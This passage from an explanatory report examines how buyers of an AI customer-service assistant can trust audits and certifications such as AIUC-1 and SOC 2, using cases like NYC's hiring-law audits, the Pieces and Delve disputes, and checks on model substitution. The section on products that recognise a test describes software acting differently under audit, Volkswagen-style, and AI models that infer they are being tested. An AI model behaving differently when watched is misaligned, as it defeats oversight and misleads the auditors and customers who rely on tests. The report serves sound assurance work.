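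In Sensiba's announcement that it was joining the scheme's auditors, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that assurance should be "grounded in evidence of how AI systems actually behave". He was stating a general aim, not answering Zeltser. The quarterly tests fit that aim well, but F001, F002 and the failure plans do not. Zeltser's objection does not mention the failure plans. A single certificate covers all of them, so a reader who sees only the certificate may assume that testers checked something that an auditor only read about.

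### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together

In October 2026, AIUC and AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint certification. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

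The two work well together because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers months of operation, which a first AIUC-1 audit can hardly do for new safeguards. The AIUC-1 tests examine what the assistant tells customers, which a SOC 2 accountant may never look at. The airline would use the SOC 2 report and its list of tested incidents to check the four-hour promise, and the AIUC-1 results to check for invented refunds. It would need both to check the ban on training, and would have to confirm that the SOC 2 report includes the optional criteria on confidentiality or privacy.

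Even together, the two examinations may not be comprehensive. Both could miss the timeout fault, which barely shows in the log or in test results. To be reasonably sure of finding it, the accountant or the testers would have to read the code around the filter, or test the product with the filter switched off or slowed down. An airline can explicitly ask for this when it negotiates with the maker. It should also check that both examinations cover the same version of the assistant.

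The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. AICPA has published a draft revision and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). An airline comparing two makers' reports next year may need to check which version of the criteria each accountant used.

### Four levels of assurance

A firm audited against AIUC-1 either gets a certificate or doesn't. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, propose that auditors instead state how much confidence their work supports. Their proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier AI companies. Auditors use documents, technical access and tests at every level, but rely less on the company's own claims at higher levels.

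| Level | Time and access | What auditors do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system with its safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Run private tests and some red-teaming, review documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; anything hidden on purpose |
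| 2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs, decision records and past incidents | Repeat some of the company's own tests, attack more widely, check that the audited model is the deployed one, ask staff how they really make decisions | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Monitor systems continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
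| 4, very high | Continuous; full access to the organisation and its hardware for several independent teams | Inspect sites without warning, verify hardware and logs cryptographically, attack the verification methods themselves | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Even the lowest level allows a tester to switch the filter off, which an ordinary customer can never do. Based on the figures from the 300-question test, a tester would find about 15 unsupported answers without the filter and about three with it. That gives a catch rate of roughly 80%, which the tester could not have worked out from the three failures alone.

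The move from the first level to the second matters most for the airline. At the first level, an auditor would rely on the maker's written statement that it does not train on chats, and would find only glaring contradictions. At the second, an auditor would read samples of the training logs, repeat part of the maker's filter test and ask the night engineers what they do when a complaint arrives. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and differences between policy and practice. Most of the faults in the airline example are of this kind, and nobody intended the timeout or the unwatched inbox to deceive anyone.

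The third and fourth levels, the two highest, are for readers who suspect deliberate deception. The paper suggests that the fourth might be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 the authors thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Their cost estimates for auditing a frontier developer, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second and several million dollars a year for the others. Even the lowest is more than two months of false refund promises would cost in the earlier worst case, at about C$130,000 a month. An airline would want a much smaller audit, but it can still ask the auditor which of the maker's statements nobody checked. An AIUC-1 assessment looks closest to the first level in length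 and depth, though its quarterly tests and yearly audits go on for longer.

Brundage and colleagues also give a reason for combining methods that applies even when everyone is honest. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. Parts that are safe on their own can make an unsafe product. In the assistant, for example, an accurate filter and a fairly good translator still produce unchecked answers if the translation happens after the filtering. A company can also protect its public interface well but leave the systems behind it exposed. The assistant's chat window might withstand every attack while half the maker's staff can open the stored chats.

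### Internal auditors

An internal audit team can follow the assistant all year, and unlike an outside auditor, it does not lose access to staff and systems when a contract ends. AIUC proposes that the people who deploy a high-risk system should first justify its controls, and that a separate team should then challenge their tests and thresholds. Internal auditors would next assess whether the controls are well designed and work. Outside assessors would come in where the company lacks the skills, independence or access to do this itself.

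Auditors need a way to match each piece of evidence with a test. It helps to sort the information into four types: structural (who is responsible), procedural (what staff should do), operational (what they did) and technical (how the software is built and behaves). For the assistant, the pairs might look like this.

| Type of information | Evidence | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The name of the manager who approves changes to the filter | Try to change the threshold from an account without that authority |
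| Procedural | The incident plan | Give the plan to an engineer who has never used it and time a drill |
| Operational | Six months of incident tickets | Compare their times with the airline's complaints inbox and the configuration log |
| Technical | The code that calls the filter | Run a copy with a filter that never replies |

An auditor could complete few of these tests with a document alone. The approvals file names the responsible manager, but the auditor has to try changing the threshold to find out whether the software enforces that responsibility. If the attempt succeeds, the auditor can conclude little from it without reading who was supposed to have the authority to make the change.

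Internal and outside auditors can also share the work. The maker's head of internal audit could keep the training code and the list of training runs inside the company and hire outside specialists to attack the assistant and grade its answers. Showing the specialists only what they need eases the worry about leaks. If the specialists found that the assistant promises refunds on stormy evenings, the internal team could look up the chats in the log the same day and read the code that handled them.

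## Do written commitments predict working safeguards?

Auditors who rely on documents assume that a company with careful commitments and complete records probably has safeguards that work. Critics reply that a good policy is much easier to write than to follow, so a company with weak safeguards can produce the same paperwork. Few public cases help settle the disagreement, because someone has to compare the documents with other evidence and publish the result. The best-known cases come from hiring, healthcare and data security.

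### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Two public bodies in New York City checked the same companies' documents and got very different results. The city's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must calculate how the software's selection rates or scores differ by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The law calls this a bias audit, a term *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids because the calculation covers only one type of bias. Employers with bad figures don't have to change how they hire, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), published by the state's society of accountants (NYSSCPA). Job applicants can therefore expect only that an independent auditor has calculated the figures and that the public can see a summary.

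New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reviewed the same 32 companies and reported at least 17 potential violations in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

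The 17 findings are potential violations, and several may involve the same company, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. If all 17 are confirmed, and the city's one finding is among them, the city missed 16 of the 17 problems that a more careful reader found.

However, both bodies reviewed only documents and did not run the hiring software on applicants, so nobody learned whether employers whose paperwork was in order had fairer software. The pymetrics case gives some reason to doubt that they did, since a correctly coded bias test did not prevent adverse impact in some positions.

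The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and by January 2024 it had received none. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A reviewer who read only the complaints file could not have told whether employers were obeying the law or complaints were not getting through. An empty list of incident tickets can mislead an airline in the same way.

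The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations, so it may never become clear how many were real.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

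The Texas attorney general's dispute with Pieces Technologies was over an advertised hallucination rate that nobody could have checked just by reading the company's documents. Pieces, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries from hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

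The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and called its stated hallucination rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The office announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, so no court decided what the rate was. Pieces denied breaking the state's consumer-protection law and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

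As with the airline's limit of one false promise in 100,000 answers, it would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors to support this rate. If a clinician spent five minutes on each, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Pieces may have had a quicker method, such as software that looks for errors, but the figure would then also depend on how many errors the software missed.

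The unit of the rate also matters. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 errors in 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per statement and each summary contains 20 statements, it would mean 1,080. "Severe" also needs a definition, since it could cover every error that might change a patient's treatment or only those that did.

The settlement addresses this problem of definition by requiring Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside party substantiate them. This is a sensible rule for advertising, but Pieces can comply fully without anyone outside the company learning whether the rate is right. An airline that reads a similar figure in a maker's brochure should ask how many answers were checked and who decided which errors counted.

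### The dispute over SOC 2 reports

Customers accept an accountant's signature on a SOC 2 report instead of checking a supplier's claims themselves. In February 2026, accountants warned in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, that the push for high-volume SOC work might reduce quality and objectivity.

A month later, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the start-up Delve of fraud. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations, and DeepDelver is a pseudonym for a group of its customers. They had obtained a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 draft SOC 2 reports. A text search found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the accountant's test results and conclusions before the customer had described its own system. All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak stated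 that the accountant could not test one control "because there no security incidents reported during the engagement", with the same missing word.

Delve replied in *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues no reports. It said its software gives customers a draft to edit, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and write the final opinion. It also said that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its pre-filled board minutes are templates rather than evidence.

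This is a fair defence of shared wording in the description of a control, but a much weaker defence of shared findings of fact. All 259 Type 2 reports also stated that the company had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. By the formula for clean samples, 259 such results in a row would be surprising unless fewer than 1.2% of companies make such a change in three months, which is hard to believe of start-ups. Either the accountants replaced the sentence before they signed, or some of them signed a statement that nobody had checked.

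The signed reports are therefore the crucial evidence. DeepDelver compared draft and final reports for several companies and found that only the signature differed. Delve maintains that the auditors did their own work.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation involved in audits, and offering all active customers a free re-audit. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign built partly on fabricated claims.

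Delve confirmed that its audit-tracking spreadsheet is real when it complained that somebody had taken it. It also accepts that it supplied templates and draft reports. The central charge, that accountants signed reports without testing anything, remains an allegation. If it is true, the reports are not evidence of either good or poor security at Delve's customers. Those customers may still be liable for relying on flawed certifications, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

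The AICPA treats the problem as not limited to one vendor. In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki described vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signs without performing an examination. She said such a report has "zero value", but that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the technology properly.

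In peer review, accountants from outside the firm periodically inspect a sample of its files. In May 2026 AICPA warned these reviewers that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, if a firm's timetable looks unreasonably short, for example, the reviewer can pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not adapt its work to each client, the examinations count as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to take corrective action.

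Comparing reports is necessary because a boilerplate report can look good on its own. An airline that receives one report from the assistant's maker would have trouble telling whether it is boilerplate. But the airline probably holds reports from dozens of other suppliers, and if two of those suppliers used the same accounting firm, it can compare their test results.

### Commitments that are hard to break

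A company can also keep all its written promises and still have weak safeguards if the promises demand little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 developers of advanced AI describe how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that matched the best one on each criterion would have scored 54%.

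These scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A developer with a thin policy might have excellent safeguards. Many of the commitments are too vague for an auditor to test. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, it complies whether it pauses or not. Seven of the 12 developers also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might have asked for firmer wording.

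A promise of outside review can be just as limited. In October 2024 Anthropic committed to commissioning one about once a year, but only to check whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that staff ran each required test and sent the results to the right people without assessing whether the safeguards would stop an attack. Similarly, a reviewer of the airline assistant could confirm that managers had approved every change to the filter's threshold without checking what the filter catches.

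Anthropic has revised its policy since then, so anyone relying on the review needs to read the current terms. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of changes. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of each commitment as it stood at the start of the audit period.

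### The defenders' reply

Defenders of policy review can accept all this and argue that the failures came from careless record review, which auditors can correct by reading more closely, comparing more documents and tracing each claim to its origin. They can point out that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in documents where the city had found one, and that DeepDelver built much of its case on text searches. A peer reviewer who compares five files is also reading records.

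This reply is persuasive about New York and SOC 2, but less so about Pieces. A more careful reader of the company's advertising would have noticed sooner that the figure needed support, but someone would still have had to check many summaries against patients' records. Also, although careful readers can evidently tell bad paperwork from good, it doesn't follow that products with good paperwork work better.

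Defenders of written commitments also argue that putting a promise in writing makes a breach easier to prove and punish, even if it doesn't predict working safeguards. Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), and the state would have had a much harder case if Pieces had never advertised a number. Investors have similar protection. In 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud over claims about its AI. Each criminal charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years (Holland & Knight, 2025).

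Some newer laws penalize companies for violating their own policies. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

A penalty deters only if someone is likely to notice the violation. New York's law allows up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost an employer $547,500. If the city reads an employer's documents and notices one violation in 17, as its review of the 32 companies suggests, the expected penalty falls to about $32,000. It is lower still if the city might not read the documents.

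Liability for broken promises may also encourage vague ones. A developer that can be fined for departing from its framework has a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". An airline has more control over the wording than the public does because it negotiates its contract. It could ask the maker to stop any false refund promise within four hours of the first complaint to either company, and to pay a fixed sum for each missed deadline. Both companies could check compliance from timestamps.

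### Data that would settle the question

None of these cases compares products with good paperwork to products with bad paperwork to see which work better. Researchers could do this by having reviewers judge, from documents alone, whether a particular safeguard works in each of 200 AI products. A separate team, unaware of the verdicts, would then test the same versions of the products.

Suppose the reviewers approve 100 products and reject 100 based on their documents, and the safeguard works in 85 of the approved products and 70 of the rejected ones. If the documents were uninformative, a gap that large would appear only about one time in a hundred, so the reviewers would have learned something from them. If the numbers were 80 and 75, the gap could easily be chance, and the researchers would need a much larger sample.

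A list of certificate holders isn't enough because it leaves out the rejected products, which are essential. AIUC may be able to provide something close to the needed data by publishing how the gaps it found in firms' documents related to the results of the first tests. But its clients repair those gaps before the tests, so the documents would look less informative than they are.

This design would suit answer checks and, with drills, incident plans. It would not suit a ban on training, because outside tests reveal little about what a company does with its data. To study such a ban, researchers would have to compare the contracts with what inspectors later found in the training records and code.

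Delve's free re-audits could provide some evidence sooner. If the new accountants tested the controls listed in the original reports and published anonymous totals, anyone could see how many of those controls worked. The totals would probably make the original reports look more accurate than they were, because the customers who accepted the offer would not be a random sample and would have had time to fix problems before the accountants arrived. A high failure rate would therefore be even stronger evidence against the original reports.

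## Is the product that was checked the one customers use?

Suppose auditors find in June that the airline assistant checks every answer and lets few false ones through. That finding applies to a passenger who asks about a refund in August only if the assistant on the airline's website works as the audited one did. The maker may have submitted a different product for the audit, or changed this one since June. The airline may have altered the settings. The assistant may also behave differently when somebody is testing it.

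### Choosing what to certify

AIUC-1 contains no definition of an AI agent, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Each vendor can therefore choose which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data. Suppose a vendor sells a website assistant and a telephone version that uses a smaller, faster model. It certifies only the website assistant, but its sales page calls the company "AIUC-1 certified". The vendor may simply have submitted its most popular product, but an airline that buys the telephone version is using a product the certificate doesn't cover. Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

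Similarly, tests of a model can miss faults in the product built on it. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues that a provider's certificates and test reports can inform a buyer's checks, but do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC sells assessments of deployed systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But it is right about the assistant, because a report on the underlying model could not show that an answer goes out unchecked when the filter times out.

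### Weekly releases and quarterly tests

Suppose the maker releases a new version every Monday and testers examine the assistant once a quarter, as under AIUC-1. Of the 52 versions released in a year, they test four. The other 48, or 92%, reach passengers without an outside test.

Many releases change only minor details, such as the color of a button, so leaving some untested may be less alarming than it sounds. The risk depends on how often a release damages a safeguard and how long the damage lasts. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of breaking the filter so that it passes every draft. The chance that at least one of the 12 untested releases between two tests breaks it is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Over a year of 52 releases, it is about 41%.

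If one of the 12 untested versions breaks the filter and the next test reveals it, the fault lasts 6.5 weeks on average. At the earlier rate of 2,000 unsupported drafts a month, of which a working filter misses 200, customers would receive about 2,700 extra unsupported answers in that time. Testing every four weeks would cut the average duration to two weeks, though 39 versions a year would still go untested.

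Small changes can do more damage than engineers expect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that made the company's programming assistant worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful, until a fix on 10 April.
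- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

All of this took 47 days, so it could have begun and ended between two quarterly tests. The bug also got past Anthropic's human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. The instruction on length passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

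An auditor who tested Anthropic's models directly, through the interface that other companies' programs use, would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the product built around the models. Those faults affected code quality rather than a safeguard, but a similar edit to the airline assistant's prompt, asking for shorter answers, could easily make the assistant leave out the sentence that says a refund has conditions.

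### Changes to a rented model

The assistant can also change when its maker releases nothing, because the model supplier may update the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers change models, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address a customer's program uses to reach the model. It proposes that suppliers' customers manage these updates as they would a new version of any other software they depend on, which they can do only if they notice the updates.

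Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large shifts.

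Researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing in any quarter. The rate varied widely between suppliers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

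Only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's replies. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first, so that the model alternates between them even at its least random setting. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A product maker who missed the notice would have been using the new model under the old name without knowing it.

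A product can also change without its supplier noticing. The same paper describes faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

Other changes may be harmless. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) flagged a change at the supplier Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. They also found large differences between suppliers of the same named model. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while the version run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. An alarm is a good reason to repeat the refund questions, but it does not show that the assistant has got worse.

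A supplier that wants to hide a substitution is harder to catch, because it can send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested software trained to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, and found it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers could detect when a large model had been fully replaced, but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy.

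A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026) by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better. It calculates how improbable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in settings between honest suppliers, and counts the answers that are still too improbable. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But in one experiment it never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model. It also requires a copy of the claimed model, so a maker that rents a closed model can't use it.

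The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 endpoints run by three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. These results are weak evidence about established suppliers. But an airline can't tell from a chat window where the maker buys its model, so it should ask for the supplier's name and a copy of the contract.

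### The airline's own settings

Even if the maker and its supplier change nothing, the airline may be using a configuration that nobody tested. Suppose the testers used the stricter of the two thresholds from the 300-question test. The airline's staff then complain that they have to take over too many chats, so a manager switches to the looser threshold.

Needless refusals fall by more than half, but twice as many unsupported answers reach passengers. The manager's choice may be sensible, but the test report no longer describes this airline's assistant.

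The documents a customer adds to the product matter just as much. Testers who used only current fare rules would not have seen what happens when an airline adds its whole archive, including an old leaflet that allows claims within 90 days. An auditor can't test every customer's installation, so the airline should test its own with its own questions before passengers use it.

### When to reassess

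AIUC lists changes that should prompt an institution to reassess an AI system. The table applies part of the list to the airline assistant, with suggestions for what to check again.

| What changes | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its version or its supplier | The supplier retires the model | Refund questions; the supplier's terms on chats |
| Prompts, document sources or guardrails | An engineer changes what happens when the filter is slow | The path from the model to the customer |
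| Tools, permissions or spending limits | The assistant gains the ability to pay refunds | The limits, and ways around them |
| Monitoring, incident response or human oversight | The airline closes its night desk | The four-hour drill |
| Scale, geography or customers | The airline opens routes to Brazil | Answers in Portuguese |
| Threats and incidents | A passenger posts a successful trick online | The trick and variations on it |

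AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts, provided the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. For example, if a filter's threshold changes, the filter should be tested again, but the contract doesn't need another review. If a change takes the system beyond the tasks, data and limits that the institution approved, the institution should reconsider whether to use the system before expanding its use.

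The list is so broad that many weekly releases would include something on it. AIUC narrows it to changes "reasonably capable" of altering the risk or weakening a control, but somebody has to make that judgement. The engineer who stopped chats from freezing in a storm probably thought of the change as a fix for slow replies. A safer rule would require a check after any edit to the files containing the prompt, the settings or the code between the model and the customer, whatever the engineer thought of the change.

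Brundage and colleagues would have each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. For example, the finding on the assistant's filter might be valid only while the threshold is at least 0.7 and the named model is in use. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The conditions only help if somebody monitors them, and the product's maker may be slow to announce that a finding has lapsed.

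### Products that recognise a test

A product can pass a genuine test and still fail in ordinary use, as some of the Volkswagen group's diesel cars did. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in these cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

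The software could recognise the test because the procedure was fixed and public. It used signals including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate of conformity, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. The laboratory readings behind those certificates were accurate, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

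A dishonest maker could have the assistant apply a strict filter to the auditor's chats and a cheaper, weaker one to everybody else's, if the auditor's questions came from known accounts, lacked booking numbers or arrived at regular intervals. Cai and colleagues describe how a model supplier could similarly recognise questions from a well-known benchmark and use the genuine model only for those. An inspector might find such a rule in the code if the company hands over all of it.

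The two versions can also differ without any intent to deceive. Testers often use a separate copy of the product with so little traffic that the filter always responds in time. Recent AI models also often infer that they may be in a test, and if they then behave differently, an inspector won't find a line of code that causes it.

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Testers of the assistant can similarly use ordinary customer accounts, copy the style of real messages, including typing errors, and send them at irregular times. This makes a test harder to recognise, though testers can never be sure they have removed every clue.

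### Matching the audit to the running software

Auditors can record hashes of a product's files to show which version they examined. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The audit report would give hashes for the code, the prompt, the settings and the document collection, along with the name and version of the rented model. If a dispute arises in August, anyone with the August files can check whether they match the ones the auditor examined in June. But for a rented model, the auditor usually has only the supplier's word that the name still refers to the same model.

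The inspector also needs to know that the code they read produced the program that customers use. Engineers turn source code into a runnable program in a step called a build. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same code and tools gives an identical program, down to the last bit. The inspector can then build the program independently and compare its hash with that of the maker's program. This takes some preparation, because many builds insert the date or fetch the latest version of a component. Even then, the maker could supply the hash of one program and run another.

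Hardware attestation can show whether the software running is the version that was approved. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust protection against a supplier that secretly swaps models. In their test of a small model handling 64 requests at once, running it in the protected part of the chip cut total output by less than 3% and delayed the first word by 11 milliseconds.

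The main obstacle is that suppliers have to offer it. They would also have to provide trustworthy hashes of their models and open the surrounding software to inspection, and everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement may not cover settings that the program reads after it starts, so a manager could still lower the threshold unnoticed.

Attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, and a signed statement to that effect would have been true. To find a rule that detects tests, somebody has to read the code or observe the product in ordinary use.

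### Sampling real answers and retesting

The most direct way to check what customers receive is to grade a random sample of the answers they were given. These answers come from the current version, with the airline's own settings, in real conversations. The airline can record them as they appear on its website, so it does not need to rely on the maker's log.

Suppose the airline grades 100 answers a week, which takes about eight hours at five minutes each, and raises an alarm if two or more are unsupported. While the filter works, about 0.2% of delivered answers are unsupported, and the airline can expect roughly one false alarm a year. If a release breaks the filter completely, the share rises to 2%, and each weekly sample has a 60% chance of raising the alarm. The airline would notice in less than two weeks on average, instead of the 6.5 weeks it would take with the quarterly test.

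A sample this small would not reveal a subtle fault, such as one that raises the number of unsupported answers from 200 to 209 a month. Graders would also find errors only after passengers had read them, and the sample would rarely include an unusual attack. The airline should remove names and booking numbers before anyone grades the chats.

Retesting before each release can prevent some of that harm. The maker could run a few hundred refund questions every week, grade the answers automatically, and have people check the failures. An outside tester should keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. Since its faults in the spring, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets, instead of the one it uses to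 test new features.

AI models could help by reading the code changes in all 52 releases. Anthropic gave two of its models the change that contained its March bug, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was only one bug, and the engineers already knew about it. But an AI reviewer can read a change on the day an engineer writes it, before any passenger uses the new version.

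## How strong is each kind of evidence, and how much do they add together?

Suppose the airline has three pieces of evidence about the version of the assistant that its passengers use: a policy that requires a groundedness filter, an inspector's report on the code, and a test report. It has to decide how much each should raise its confidence in the filter, and how much the second and third add to the first. The closest measurements come from software security, where researchers have run code review and attack testing on the same programs and counted the flaws each method found.

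### One reviewer and one attack tool

In a programming contest, nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same small web application, a community site. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) looked for security flaws in all nine programs. Finifter read the code, spending between 99 and 256 minutes on each program, and confirmed every suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers also ran Burp Suite, an automated tool that attacks a website from outside, and checked its findings by hand.

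The reviewer and the tool together found 91 flaws in nine programs. The reviewer found 71 and the tool found 39, with only 19 in common. That overlap is misleading, because 18 of the 19 came from one program that had no protection against a common type of attack. In the other eight programs, the two methods found 58 flaws, and both found only one of them.

The overlap could be this small because the methods catch different flaws, or because each caught a small random share of a huge number of flaws. The first explanation is much more plausible, because the second would imply roughly one flaw for every 24 lines of code. That figure comes from a calculation biologists use to count fish. In those eight programs, the reviewer found one of the tool's 18 flaws. If the reviewer caught the same share of all flaws, the reviewer's own 41 finds would imply a total of 738. The estimate is very rough,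 since it depends on a single shared flaw.

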